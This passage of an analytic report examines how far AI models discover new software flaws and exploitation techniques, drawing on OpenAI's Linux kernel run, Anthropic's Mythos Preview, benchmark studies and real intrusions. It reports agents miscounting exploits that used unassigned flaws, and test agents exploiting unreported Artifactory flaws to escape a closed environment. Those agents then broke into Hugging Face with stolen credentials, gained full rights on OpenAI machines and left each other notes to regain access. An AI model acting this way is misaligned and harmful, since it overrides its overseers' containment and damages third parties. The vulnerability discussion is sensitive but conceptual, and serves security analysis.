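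The number of exploits rose steeply during the year. OpenAI said in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, had produced 24. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 for $513,690, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report. That is about $3,090 each, and by October the cost per exploit had fallen by more than half. The rise from 166 to 948 doesn't reflect the new model alone, because OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October and had probably improved how it organised the agents.

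OpenAI also tried a harder target, an adapted copy of the system used in Google's kernelCTF contest, which pays people who can break into a hardened version of Linux with fewer exposed parts. The agents built 21 exploits that gave full rights, in 112 hours and for $32,936. The contest had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this kind from all its entrants in 2026. Google has not judged OpenAI's 21, but if most would qualify, this hardening raised the cost of an exploit only slightly, from about $1,280 to about $1,570.

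OpenAI's estimate that the 948 exploits were worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million is less convincing. OpenAI multiplied the number of exploits by $20,000 and by $70,000, the prices two hacking contests have paid for a single Linux exploit. Contests pay that much because such exploits are rare, so nobody would pay the same for the 948th.

All of these exploits start from an ordinary account, so an outsider would first need another way in, such as a stolen password. But OpenAI's researchers warn that, for an attacker with enough money, an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches is now effectively as good as one with full rights.

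### How much of the Linux run outsiders have confirmed

By the end of the ten days, Linux's developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43. People were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. If those groups don't overlap, they total 403 flaws, or 43%.

TechRadar takes the patched flaws as a sign that not everything OpenAI found was new. Help Net Security doesn't say how many of the public reports came from OpenAI and how many from other people, although OpenAI did thank the wider security community for contributing findings. If other people independently reported many of the 403 flaws, that would be good evidence that those flaws were real, but it would also mean that people outside OpenAI knew about many of them by the time OpenAI published the list. Help Net Security doesn't report whether the agents that read the code could also search the web,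 which would matter for any flaw that people were already discussing.

OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for the remaining 545 flaws. OpenAI asked outside experts on Linux exploitation about ten techniques its researchers believed were new, but Help Net Security doesn't mention any outside check of the total. TechRadar thought the announcement read like "guerilla marketing" for a model that OpenAI didn't name.

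In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but OpenAI's human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. Similarly, agents in *ExploitGym* often broke in through a neighbouring flaw. After the early run, OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. Its security researchers also review every exploit and patch before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

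A mistake of that kind affects the count of distinct flaws more than the danger. A computer can test whether an exploit of this type turns an ordinary account into an administrator's, so I would be surprised if hundreds of the 1,169 exploits didn't work. Grouping them into 948 flaws takes more judgement, because someone has to decide when two exploits share the same underlying error. I would therefore trust the claim that the agents had hundreds of working exploits more than the exact number, or the claim that each flaw was unknown.

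### What a crash can prove

Most of the published flaws that models have found are memory errors, partly because a computer can confirm them. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program that misuses memory and reports the error. A model's false alarm produces no such report, so researchers can discard it without reading it. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them proved genuine.

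Errors of logic are harder to confirm, because the program does nothing that a tool would detect as forbidden. If the library's login page from the first section lets in a member who never entered the second code, it hasn't misused any memory, so somebody has to understand what the page was meant to do. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including ways to log in without a password, but they admit that their near-perfect check on whether reports are right doesn't work for these flaws. None of the login flaws they had reported was patched by April, so outsiders couldn't check those either.

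Even with memory errors, a crash does not always show that a model triggered the intended flaw. Lee and colleagues tested six combinations of model and agent program on 344 known flaws in Linux and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. A grader that accepted any suitable crash counted 581 successes. The researchers then examined the evidence by hand and found that the intended flaw had caused only 464 of those crashes, so a fifth of the successes had been counted wrongly.

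The researchers found a bigger problem with the Linux results. In an earlier round, they had let the agents' programs run with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes in that round on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but 49 of them no longer worked from an ordinary account. An attacker who already has administrator rights has what most intruders want. OpenAI's exploits avoid this objection because they start from an ordinary account and end with full rights.

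The same test turned up two zero-days by accident. Lee and colleagues ran each crashing input on both the old and latest versions of the software. If the latest version also crashed, the agent might have found a flaw that nobody had fixed. This check revealed two flaws in V8, Chrome's engine, which Google then repaired. One allowed an escape from V8's sandbox. The researchers developed it into full control of the engine, and Google paid them $20,000. The agent also found a third flaw, in Firefox's engine, but somebody else had already reported it.

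These numbers are small, but Google and Mozilla, which had no stake in the test, decided which flaws were new. The researchers had told the agents which type of flaw to look for and which source files to read, because those files had once contained a known flaw of that type. The agents still had to find a different flaw by themselves.

### The advantage of having the source code

Nearly all of the confirmed finds are in open-source software, where the model can read the source code and run its own copy repeatedly. An intruder can do the same with Linux or OpenSSL, so the results hold for software of that kind. They are weaker evidence about software that isn't open source.

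Commercial programs usually come without source code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct a plausible version of the code from the finished program, then search both for flaws. They report flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in the built-in software of smartphones, but none of these had been patched and made public by April. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Windows, agents without source code caused crashes that the researchers could replay, which is better evidence that a model can find flaws without source code.

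A company's own web application is even harder to search for flaws. An outsider often has neither the source code nor a copy of the program, and can only send requests to the live site and read the replies. Anthropic did its thousand runs on OpenBSD in its own containers, where they disturbed nobody, but every run against a bank's website would give the bank a chance to notice. The large searches by Anthropic and OpenAI therefore don't show how well a model would do under those conditions, though an intruder could still use their method to find a flaw in a standard product that the bank runs.

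### What maintainers have seen

Open-source maintainers have had to deal with both the real finds and the false ones. The number of flaws with CVE numbers fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to a graph that kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman shared in 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). TechSpot attributes the rise to AI systems, including the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects.

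The graph suggests that the flaws being found are real, since maintainers usually fix only real ones. But it doesn't show how many would be useful to an intruder, because Linux's developers assign CVE numbers very freely, on the grounds that almost any error in a kernel might matter for security. Some of the increase must also come from people searching harder, with or without a model.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint project in which the security company uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws in open-source software. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, fixed the flaws reported to them "almost immediately". The company also reported several security problems in python.org, the site that distributes the Python language. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits' engineers set the goals, and GPT-5.5-Cyber made useful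 choices about where to look and which possible flaws were too weak to pursue. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner, so it isn't a neutral judge of the model's ability, but the fixes are public.

Other maintainers have struggled with bad reports. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program built into an enormous number of devices, cancelled their bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wanted to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, many of them written with AI. A false report can look as detailed as a true one, and a volunteer may need hours to show that it's wrong.

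That burden falls much more on defenders than on attackers. An attacker with a list of 100 possible flaws, 90 of them imaginary, can test them all on a private copy of the program and keep the ten that work. A model that reports many false flaws can therefore still help attackers, even if it is useless to the program's maintainers.

Human checking is now the slowest part of the process. Carlini had hundreds more possible Linux flaws that he hadn't reported because nobody had confirmed them yet, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. OpenAI had sent out hundreds of its Linux reports by November, starting with the most serious at the kernel community's suggestion, and was still working through the rest.

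While a report awaits action, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it. Disclosure then exposes every machine without the fix, as happened with the BeyondTrust flaw.

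## Does finding an unknown flaw take new ideas, or known patterns applied to new code?

A flaw can be new even if the ideas needed to find it are old. A student may solve an equation that appears in no textbook with a method that every textbook teaches. Likewise, a model may find an unreported flaw, or zero-day, by applying a pattern it learned from thousands of earlier flaws, without having any new idea about security.

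### What a zero-day find rules out

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't find a zero-day by recall, because it can recall only what was in its training data, and nobody had written about a flaw that nobody knew of.

The second premise is usually true of the exact flaw, but an unknown flaw can closely resemble one that somebody has already described. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Maddie Stone (2022) of Project Zero, Google's team for studying zero-days, reports that a zero-day used against Apple's Safari browser was "very, very similar" to a flaw fixed in Chromium in January 2020. A model trained on the Chromium fix would have had a good description of the Safari flaw before anyone reported it.

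Finding a zero-day doesn't prove that a model had a new idea, because the model could have applied a remembered pattern to unfamiliar code. On the library's login page, for example, a model can find the forgotten step because it has read about similar mistakes elsewhere. A zero-day find rules out memory of the particular flaw, but not memory of its class or of a technique for exploiting it.

The fact that the flaws were hard to find doesn't show that finding them took new ideas. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, in programs that experts audit so often that almost all the trivial flaws are gone. The remaining flaws are hard to find, but they belong to a class that programmers have known about for decades.

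### Three familiar errors in OpenBSD

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is the best case for seeing what a model had to work out, because its maintainers have patched it and Carlini and colleagues have published a full analysis. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. The flaw was in the code that updates this list. Crashing the machine took three separate errors.

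One was that the program checked whether the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. This was normally harmless, because a stretch that began too early had the same effect as one that began in the right place.

Another flaw would, in one situation, make the program delete the only gap on its list and then write to that deleted gap while trying to attach a new one to it. The situation looked impossible, because a single number would have to be both below one value and above a larger one.

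The last error was in how the program compared numbers. These numbers start again after reaching a maximum, like the hours on a clock. It is clear which of two nearby hours is earlier, but six o'clock is as far before twelve as it is after. The program's comparisons failed in much the same way for numbers that were very far apart. Genuine messages never contain such numbers, but the missing check allowed an attacker to send one. The program then treated the same number as both low enough and high enough, which produced the impossible situation.

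All three are textbook errors. Nearly identical missing checks have appeared in other software. Stone (2022), in a review of that year's first zero-days, describes an iPhone fix that limited how large a size could be but not how small, so attackers could get in again. Carlini and colleagues describe an old Linux flaw in which the program rechecked an upper limit but not the lower one. No textbook contained the fact that the three errors occurred together in this part of OpenBSD, or that each removed the reason for ignoring the others. In Boden's terms, the discovery was a combination.

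A 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, the video software, has a similar structure. The program used a particular number to mean "nothing here", but a counter elsewhere could reach the same number. Normal videos don't push the counter that high, and neither did the millions of random files that automated testers had fed to the program. Programmers have long known about both parts of the mistake, but finding this flaw required noticing that the two numbers could coincide.

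### Does a new combination count as new reasoning?

Someone who thinks it takes new ideas can point out that searching for known errors one at a time would probably have missed the OpenBSD flaw. Viewed separately, the missing check would have seemed harmless and the bad write unreachable. Finding the flaw required recognizing that a seemingly self-contradictory condition could hold. Nobody had written that down, so the model must have inferred it. Mathematicians mostly prove new theorems from established results, and we don't say that they are only remembering. OpenBSD's own developers had also missed the flaw since 1998.

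Someone who thinks finding this flaw took no new ideas can reply that good auditors already ask whether a program checks both ends of a range and what happens when a counter wraps around. An auditor who patiently asked both questions about this code would have had a fair chance of finding the flaw, so it may have survived so long only because nobody did. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about their FreeBSD find. They think models can search files that people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before". On this account, Mythos Preview found the flaw through patient searching, a method Rob Joyce's hackers also used.

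I think the model used old ideas to reach a new conclusion. As far as anyone knows, it inferred the flaw rather than recalling it or being told about it. But a security researcher who reads the analysis learns about a flaw in OpenBSD and very little about security in general. So a model could have found this flaw without being able to come up with new ideas, as long as it could draw new conclusions about a program.

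### What smaller models recognise

If finding these flaws mostly took knowledge of familiar patterns, weaker models should also recognise them when shown the right code. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* in April 2026. AISLE builds an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such a system matters more than the model inside it. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD. The models had no tools and couldn't run anything.

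All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. But a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would do equally well. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave most of the models both the faulty function and the repaired one. Six of them had three attempts at each version:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Answer on OpenBSD |
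|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Explained the whole flaw |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Called the code secure |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Misread the comparisons |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Explained most of it |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Saw the bad write, dismissed the wraparound |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Found none of the three errors |

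The six models were right about the repaired code in only 6 of 18 attempts. Their most common mistake was to claim that a length could be negative and so get past the new check. Programs often have that error, but in FreeBSD this length can't be negative. The models were applying a known pattern without checking whether it fitted. Most of them correctly worked out how much room the faulty function had left, so they weren't just flagging code indiscriminately, but they were better at recognising a familiar kind of error than at following the program's logic.

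Larger models have made the same kind of mistake. Fort also tested models on a short program that looks like a textbook case of letting a user tamper with a database query but discards the user's text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently but wrongly answered that the text reached the query. OpenAI's o3 correctly identified the program as safe and its safety as accidental. Claude Opus 4.6 was also right, but GPT-OSS-120b was wrong, despite doing best on FreeBSD and OpenBSD.

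The OpenBSD results are more useful here because Fort recorded which errors each model identified. DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 4 found the bad write but missed the other two errors. Kimi K2 also found that the comparison could fail. Only GPT-OSS-120b combined all three errors. The models thus found single errors fairly often but rarely combined them, which supports the view that combining them takes more than remembering patterns.

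Finding the flaw doesn't seem to take a frontier model, though. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120b in August 2025, months before anybody published the flaw, so it can't have been in the model's training data. But Fort says that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound. That hint reveals one of the three errors, arguably the hardest to think of. Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve searching on their own.

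### Is choosing where to look the hard part?

The obvious objection to Fort is that someone had already found the flaw, and his models only had to examine a very small piece of code containing it. A kernel has thousands of files, and a model that reports flaws in most of them would be useless for deciding which to investigate.

AISLE tried to answer this with a program that goes through a whole codebase using cheap models. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, with models as small as those in Fort's test, and also led to the discovery of new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new flaws matter more than the rediscovery because AISLE's staff already knew about the old flaw when they built the program.

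An outside test gave a less clear result. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's program with two open-weight models on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, about 50 files. At first both models appeared to miss it, which suggests at least that a single run of a cheap model isn't reliable. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* points out that one run doesn't have to be enough, because a tester can run a model ten times for the same money if each run costs a tenth as much.

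These searches concern the FreeBSD flaw, the easier of the two. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that all eight models Fort tested identified it, but only one fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw, and that AISLE's follow-up rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw. For OpenBSD, AISLE reports only candidates. The researcher who reproduced an OpenBSD crash for APNIC also credits the workflow around the model more than the model itself, but he was steering the model by hand.

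Even if choosing where to look is the hard part, it may not take new ideas. Anthropic dealt with the problem mainly by searching nearly everywhere, and any experienced programmer could have roughly matched Mythos Preview's ranking of the files. When o3 found the Linux flaw, Heelan had already chosen the code for it to examine.

Within a file, the model still has to decide which lines to suspect, out of perhaps thousands, and which suspicions to test. A better model wastes less effort on this, but a worse one can partly make up for it with more runs, as long as something else, such as a crash, separates the real flaws from the imaginary ones. So I think the search is evidence more of persistence and good judgement than of originality.

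### How new are the zero-days that attackers use?

Zero-days that people found and used in real attacks show how much originality attackers needed before AI models could help them. Google's researchers have examined these flaws year by year and found surprisingly little that was new.

Of the 58 zero-days that researchers caught attackers using in 2021, only two stood out to Stone as novel. Thirty-nine were memory errors, most of them of well-known types. Attackers also kept returning to the same parts of the same programs. In one case, two researchers found a flaw in Apple's software by looking for flaws similar to an earlier zero-day, and presented it at a conference. An exploit that attackers used against Mac computers relied on the same technique as the exploit in the researchers' talk.

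Many zero-days resemble a specific earlier flaw, not just a general type. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 17 of the 41 zero-days caught in 2022 (41%) as variants of publicly known flaws, up from 25% in 2020. At least seven of the 17 were variants of zero-days attackers had used the year before.

Most variants arise from incomplete repairs. Sometimes the vendor blocks the route one exploit used but leaves the underlying error, so attackers find another route to it. Sometimes the same error remains in a part of the system that nobody checked. A repair can also be undone by accident. Developers fixed a flaw in Apple's browser engine in 2013 and accidentally brought it back in 2016, and attackers were using it in 2022. It was a zero-day by Google's definition, but a model could have learned about the original flaw from material nearly ten years old.

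Google lists several possible reasons for the rise from 25% to 41%. Attackers may be using more variants, vendors may be repairing flaws less thoroughly, or researchers may have become better at recognising variants or at catching attackers who use them. The last possibility would bias the figures, because defenders who have studied one flaw are more likely to notice its variants than something entirely unfamiliar. The real share of original zero-days was probably higher than these reviews suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

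Google also noticed that different people often found the same flaw independently. One of its explanations is that researchers read the same publications and get similar ideas from them. A language model is trained on an enormous number of those publications, so it should be good at producing similar ideas.

### One pattern, five Linux flaws

In spring 2026, one published pattern quickly led to several more zero-days in Linux. On 29 April, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Bugcrowd reports that Theori's AI system found the flaw in about an hour from a single prompt.

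*Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, groups Copy Fail with four later flaws. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and an ordinary user can read many of these files but not change them. According to Rice, all five flaws come from kernel code that changes data in place without checking whether it belongs to one of these shared copies. A user can therefore alter the copy that the rest of the system uses.

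| Flaw | When it became known | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Disclosed 29 April | In the kernel's encryption code |
| Dirty Frag (two flaws) | Reported privately 29–30 April, public 7 May | Same pattern in the networking code |
| Fragnesia | Disclosed 13 May | An old error that the Dirty Frag repair made exploitable |
| PinTheft | Disclosed shortly afterwards | Similar result, in a less widely used part of networking |

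Rice thinks the later flaws were found because researchers gave the first disclosure to their own AI systems and looked for more. That fits Fragnesia well, since it depended on the repair of Dirty Frag, but it is less certain for Dirty Frag. Hyunwoo Kim reported both of Dirty Frag's flaws to Linux's maintainers, with proposed repairs, within about a day of Copy Fail's disclosure. Either the published pattern was enough for Kim to find two more flaws almost at once, or Kim had already been working on them. A second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, also reported Dirty Frag on 30 April, which could support either explanation.

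PinTheft doesn't fit the pattern as neatly as Rice suggests. By his own description, the kernel loses track of who owns a piece of memory, and the attacker uses that mistake to alter a shared copy. The outcome is the same as in the other flaws, but the original error is different. A researcher who knew about Copy Fail would have known what outcome to aim for, but would still have had to find a new way to reach it.

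Most people who followed up Copy Fail added nothing of substance. People posted more than 300 collections of code online that they claimed contained original versions of the exploit, but Rice found that over 85% of those VulnCheck reviewed were copies or had only cosmetic changes, such as coloured text. However, at least one published exploit that was supposed to use Fragnesia actually used a flaw nobody had reported, which its author had apparently found without realising it.

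### Who says a technique is new?

The evidence so far concerns new flaws. A new exploitation technique would be a better sign of originality, since it can work on many flaws, but it is harder to verify. A computer can confirm that a flaw causes a crash, but judging whether a technique is new requires someone who knows the field.

Human attackers have sometimes relied on new techniques. Both of the novel zero-days in Stone's review were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones by the spyware company NSO. One used an ordinary arithmetic error, but two Google researchers considered the exploit built on it among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. The other let attackers escape the phone's restrictions using only logic errors, which is rare. Attackers used FORCEDENTRY against real people, and it worked without the victim clicking on anything. They probably needed an attack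 this sophisticated, because a modern iPhone's protections stop most simpler ones.

Experts don't always agree on what is new in a model's work. When Mythos Preview exploited the FreeBSD flaw, its planned attack was too large for the space available, and it found a way round this. Fort calls that "the genuinely creative step", while Carlini and colleagues describe the exploit as "rather standard", though they had more reason to praise it. None of the models Fort asked came up with the same solution, but several proposed others, one of which would have needed less space. Nobody tested these, but if one works, Mythos Preview's idea wasn't necessary for gaining access to the server.

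The best-supported claim of a new technique comes from ExploitBench. Public exploits for one 2023 flaw in V8 worked only some of the time, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, as saying he knew of no public information about the technique. Lee is a good judge because he specialises in this kind of exploit and doesn't work for Anthropic.

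However, Lee also says he had privately discussed "precisely this exploit plan" with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the flaw. They dropped it because it seemed too complicated, whereas the model carried it out. So the idea was new to the model, unless it had leaked into the training data, but two people had already had it. In Boden's terms, it was psychologically but not historically new.

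This suggests that some techniques remain unused because they are too much trouble, not because nobody has thought of them. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect defences that mainly make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because models get through tedious work quickly, and expect defences that create a real barrier to hold up better. If so, a model could defeat some defences that stop human experts without being more inventive than those experts.

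Mythos Preview used the V8 technique only in a test, on a flaw that Google had already patched, so no intrusion depended on it. Reliability would matter to a real attacker, who may get only one attempt before the victim notices, but here the new technique improved an existing way in.

According to The Hacker News, OpenAI says that "to the best of our knowledge" its agents discovered and used at least ten new techniques for exploiting Linux during its search of the kernel. Help Net Security reports that these came from a sample of 166 exploits, and that the outside experts OpenAI consulted hadn't seen them before either. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model used in the search as GPT-6 Cyber.

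GPT-5.6 Sol also produced 166 exploits in July, so the sample may be that earlier batch, though the match could equally be a coincidence. If it is that batch, the older model found the techniques, and the larger October run may contain others.

OpenAI describes the ten only in general terms:

| What the technique does | Number |
|---|---|
| Gains higher rights by changing data, without running the attacker's own code in the kernel | 5 |
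| Uses a new kind of kernel object to fill chosen parts of memory | 2 |
| Arranges memory so that an exploit works more reliably | 2 |
| Makes the kernel treat one kind of data as another | 1 |

Attackers already had methods in all of these categories, so the ten techniques look like new members of known families, just as most zero-days are new members of known classes. They are still more significant than ten new flaws, because defenders can't remove a technique by repairing the flaw it was first used on. But they are a smaller achievement than inventing a new kind of attack.

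The claim also rests on the judgement of very few people. OpenAI chose the experts and has kept the details secret for safety reasons, so nobody else can compare the techniques with older exploits. A method can be new to everyone OpenAI asked and still be familiar to a company that sells exploits to governments, and OpenAI's wording allows for this.

It is even harder to tell whether the agents needed the techniques. The agents used them only on test machines, so no real intrusion depended on them. The two that improve reliability presumably helped with exploits that would sometimes have worked anyway. The five that gain higher rights could have been essential where Linux's protections blocked the usual methods. But an older method may have worked just as well, and the agents could have used the new ones because they happened on them and had no reason to prefer published techniques.

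A weakness in an encryption method itself would be a deeper kind of discovery, because it would affect every program that used the method correctly. The weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues report all come from mistakes programmers made when turning sound methods into code. Mythos Preview found them in widely used cryptography libraries, and some would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. One, which became public on the day of Anthropic's announcement, let an attacker bypass a check on certificates. That flaw is serious, but it is much more like the library's forgotten login step than a new way of breaking codes.

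## What knowledge did actual intrusions by AI systems draw on?

In the best-documented intrusions by AI systems, the systems relied heavily on stolen passwords and familiar tools. Agents that OpenAI was testing made heavy use of previously unknown flaws in one case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Real intrusions are harder to interpret than benchmarks, because nobody controlled what the models had read or could look up. Investigators can often tell which passwords and published exploits an agent used, but they can rarely separate what it remembered from what it worked out.

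### Familiar tools and stolen passwords

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms "a handful of successful intrusions". People chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

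Anthropic calls this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but people still made the main decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

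The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security professionals use for authorised break-in tests, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of its own programming was to connect these tools to Claude. The tools therefore supplied much of the technique, as sqlmap did for agents in *CVE-Bench*.

Claude itself mainly contributed knowledge it inferred about each target. It mapped networks, picked out valuable databases, and worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems. Rob Joyce described his NSA unit's work in much the same terms. Anthropic concludes that attackers now get their abilities more from coordinating common tools than from "technical innovation".

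That conclusion is well supported for the tools but less so for the flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude discovered vulnerabilities in its targets, and the one example Anthropic gives belongs to a well-known class. Claude looked up ways to exploit that flaw and wrote an attack to suit the target. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the flaw already had a CVE number or was an unreported error in the victim's own software, so getting in could have required anything from recognising an old flaw to discovering a new one.

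Claude's inferences were also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its results. Outsiders can verify little of this account because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for.

Some AI-assisted attacks apparently need even less. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* describes an operation that Google documented in September 2026. Attackers who had taken over a cloud resource used an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions to plan, build and run a password-stealing campaign in under six hours. The chatbot made the work faster, but nothing in NDTV's description suggests that it found a new flaw.

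### A zero-day that still needed a password

The first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI worked only with a valid username and password. According to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on attackers' use of AI, the criminals were jointly planning a mass attack. One of their scripts exploited an unreported flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The flaw let an intruder who already had the username and password skip the second step of a login. Google doesn't say how the criminals meant to get them.

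The flaw closely resembles the invented one on the library's login page. A developer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the program, which is a logic error that wouldn't cause a crash. Google argues that language models are good at finding such flaws because they can compare what a developer seems to have intended with the exceptions in the code. Finding this flaw would have taken inference about a particular program, but it is a type of flaw that has long been known.

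Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence is mostly about the script's style. The script had a great many explanatory comments, a textbook layout, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

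Google didn't name the tool, the criminals or the model, though it doubts they used its own model, Gemini. It worked with the tool's developers to fix the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack. So the case shows what the criminals had prepared, but not that they broke into anything.

Attackers have also deliberately given models knowledge of old flaws. Google saw some of them experiment with an add-on for Claude built from more than 85,000 flaw reports, which a Chinese bug-bounty site had collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to steer a model towards logic errors it might otherwise miss. It could plausibly work, since the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study did much better when given a few documents about each class of flaw. Google also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits.

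### New flaws in a closed test environment

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that an AI intruder sometimes has to find new flaws. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents running on both models broke into Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold solutions to their tests.

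The agents could reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied them with software packages, from inside the test environment. Between late June and mid-July they exploited at least three previously unreported flaws in it, one of which gave them administrator rights in June. OpenAI blocked the affected parts of the program, told JFrog on 6 July, and resumed the tests the next day. Within about two days, agents had exploited Artifactory again and reached the internet.

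OpenAI doesn't say whether a known flaw would have been enough. Its copy of Artifactory may have been missing updates, which could have left an older flaw open. However, OpenAI had just closed the route it knew about. One agent also had full rights on the virtual machine that contained its test environment, but the network controls still blocked it, so it needed a way through something that could reach the internet.

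The agents inferred the July flaws, but memory may have helped them. The research model was in training during weeks when other agents were already reaching the internet through Artifactory, so it could have learned that Artifactory was worth attacking without learning about the particular flaws. Comparing disclosure dates with the model's training cut-off wouldn't detect this.

JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs, so the claim that the flaws were real and unreported has support beyond OpenAI's own account. The flaws appear, from OpenAI's descriptions, to be new examples of known types, such as failing to check a credential properly.

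Once the agents were on the internet, they made heavy use of other people's credentials. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The agents combined these with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 workers in the service that processes users' datasets. They then collected more credentials from the systems they had entered. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

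In this part of the incident, the agents found usable flaws in someone else's live service, where every attempt risked detection. The large searches of Linux and OpenBSD couldn't show whether AI systems can do this. But Hugging Face's service accepts and processes files from strangers, which gives an intruder more opportunities than most company websites do. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

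OpenAI describes one chain of the agents' requests as "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools in unexpected ways". Boden would classify this as combination. But the chain began with a credential that the agents had already taken from Hugging Face, so it extended an existing intrusion.

### Published exploits and shared discoveries

When a published exploit was available, the agents used it. In a separate episode on 19 July, agents noticed that they were running on a version of Linux with a recently disclosed flaw. According to OpenAI, they retrieved the public exploit, adapted it to their machine, and gained full rights on it. They then moved to other systems in OpenAI's network. Because the exploit was already public, the agents had to work out only what to change in it.

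SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* notes that there seem to be no other reports of attackers using this flaw. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws only after OpenAI published its report in August, so an owner who fixed only the flaws in that catalogue would still have been exposed in July. Such a catalogue includes a flaw only after an attacker has used it, and an agent that can find and adapt a public exploit may well be the first attacker to do so.

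The agents also drew on one another's discoveries, which can spread among AI agents within days or hours. They shared credentials, tools and results through notes they left in Artifactory. After one agent worked out how to read files from Hugging Face's systems, agents in other tests repeated the method. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator rights in Artifactory using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

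### From patches to attacks

In the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, Google reported a criminal system that worked from security patches and so needed no new flaws. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the system, called exploit_agent, which Google found on an attacker's exposed server. It was connected to several language models and continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without human direction.

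The system was given the patch, but it had to infer the flaw that the patch fixed and how to exploit it. Xiao and colleagues gave their models the same task in the laboratory, but with a browser engine and Windows, which are usually harder targets than web applications. The server also held ready-made scripts for the later stages of an intrusion, including some for guessing passwords and for removing other attackers' access.

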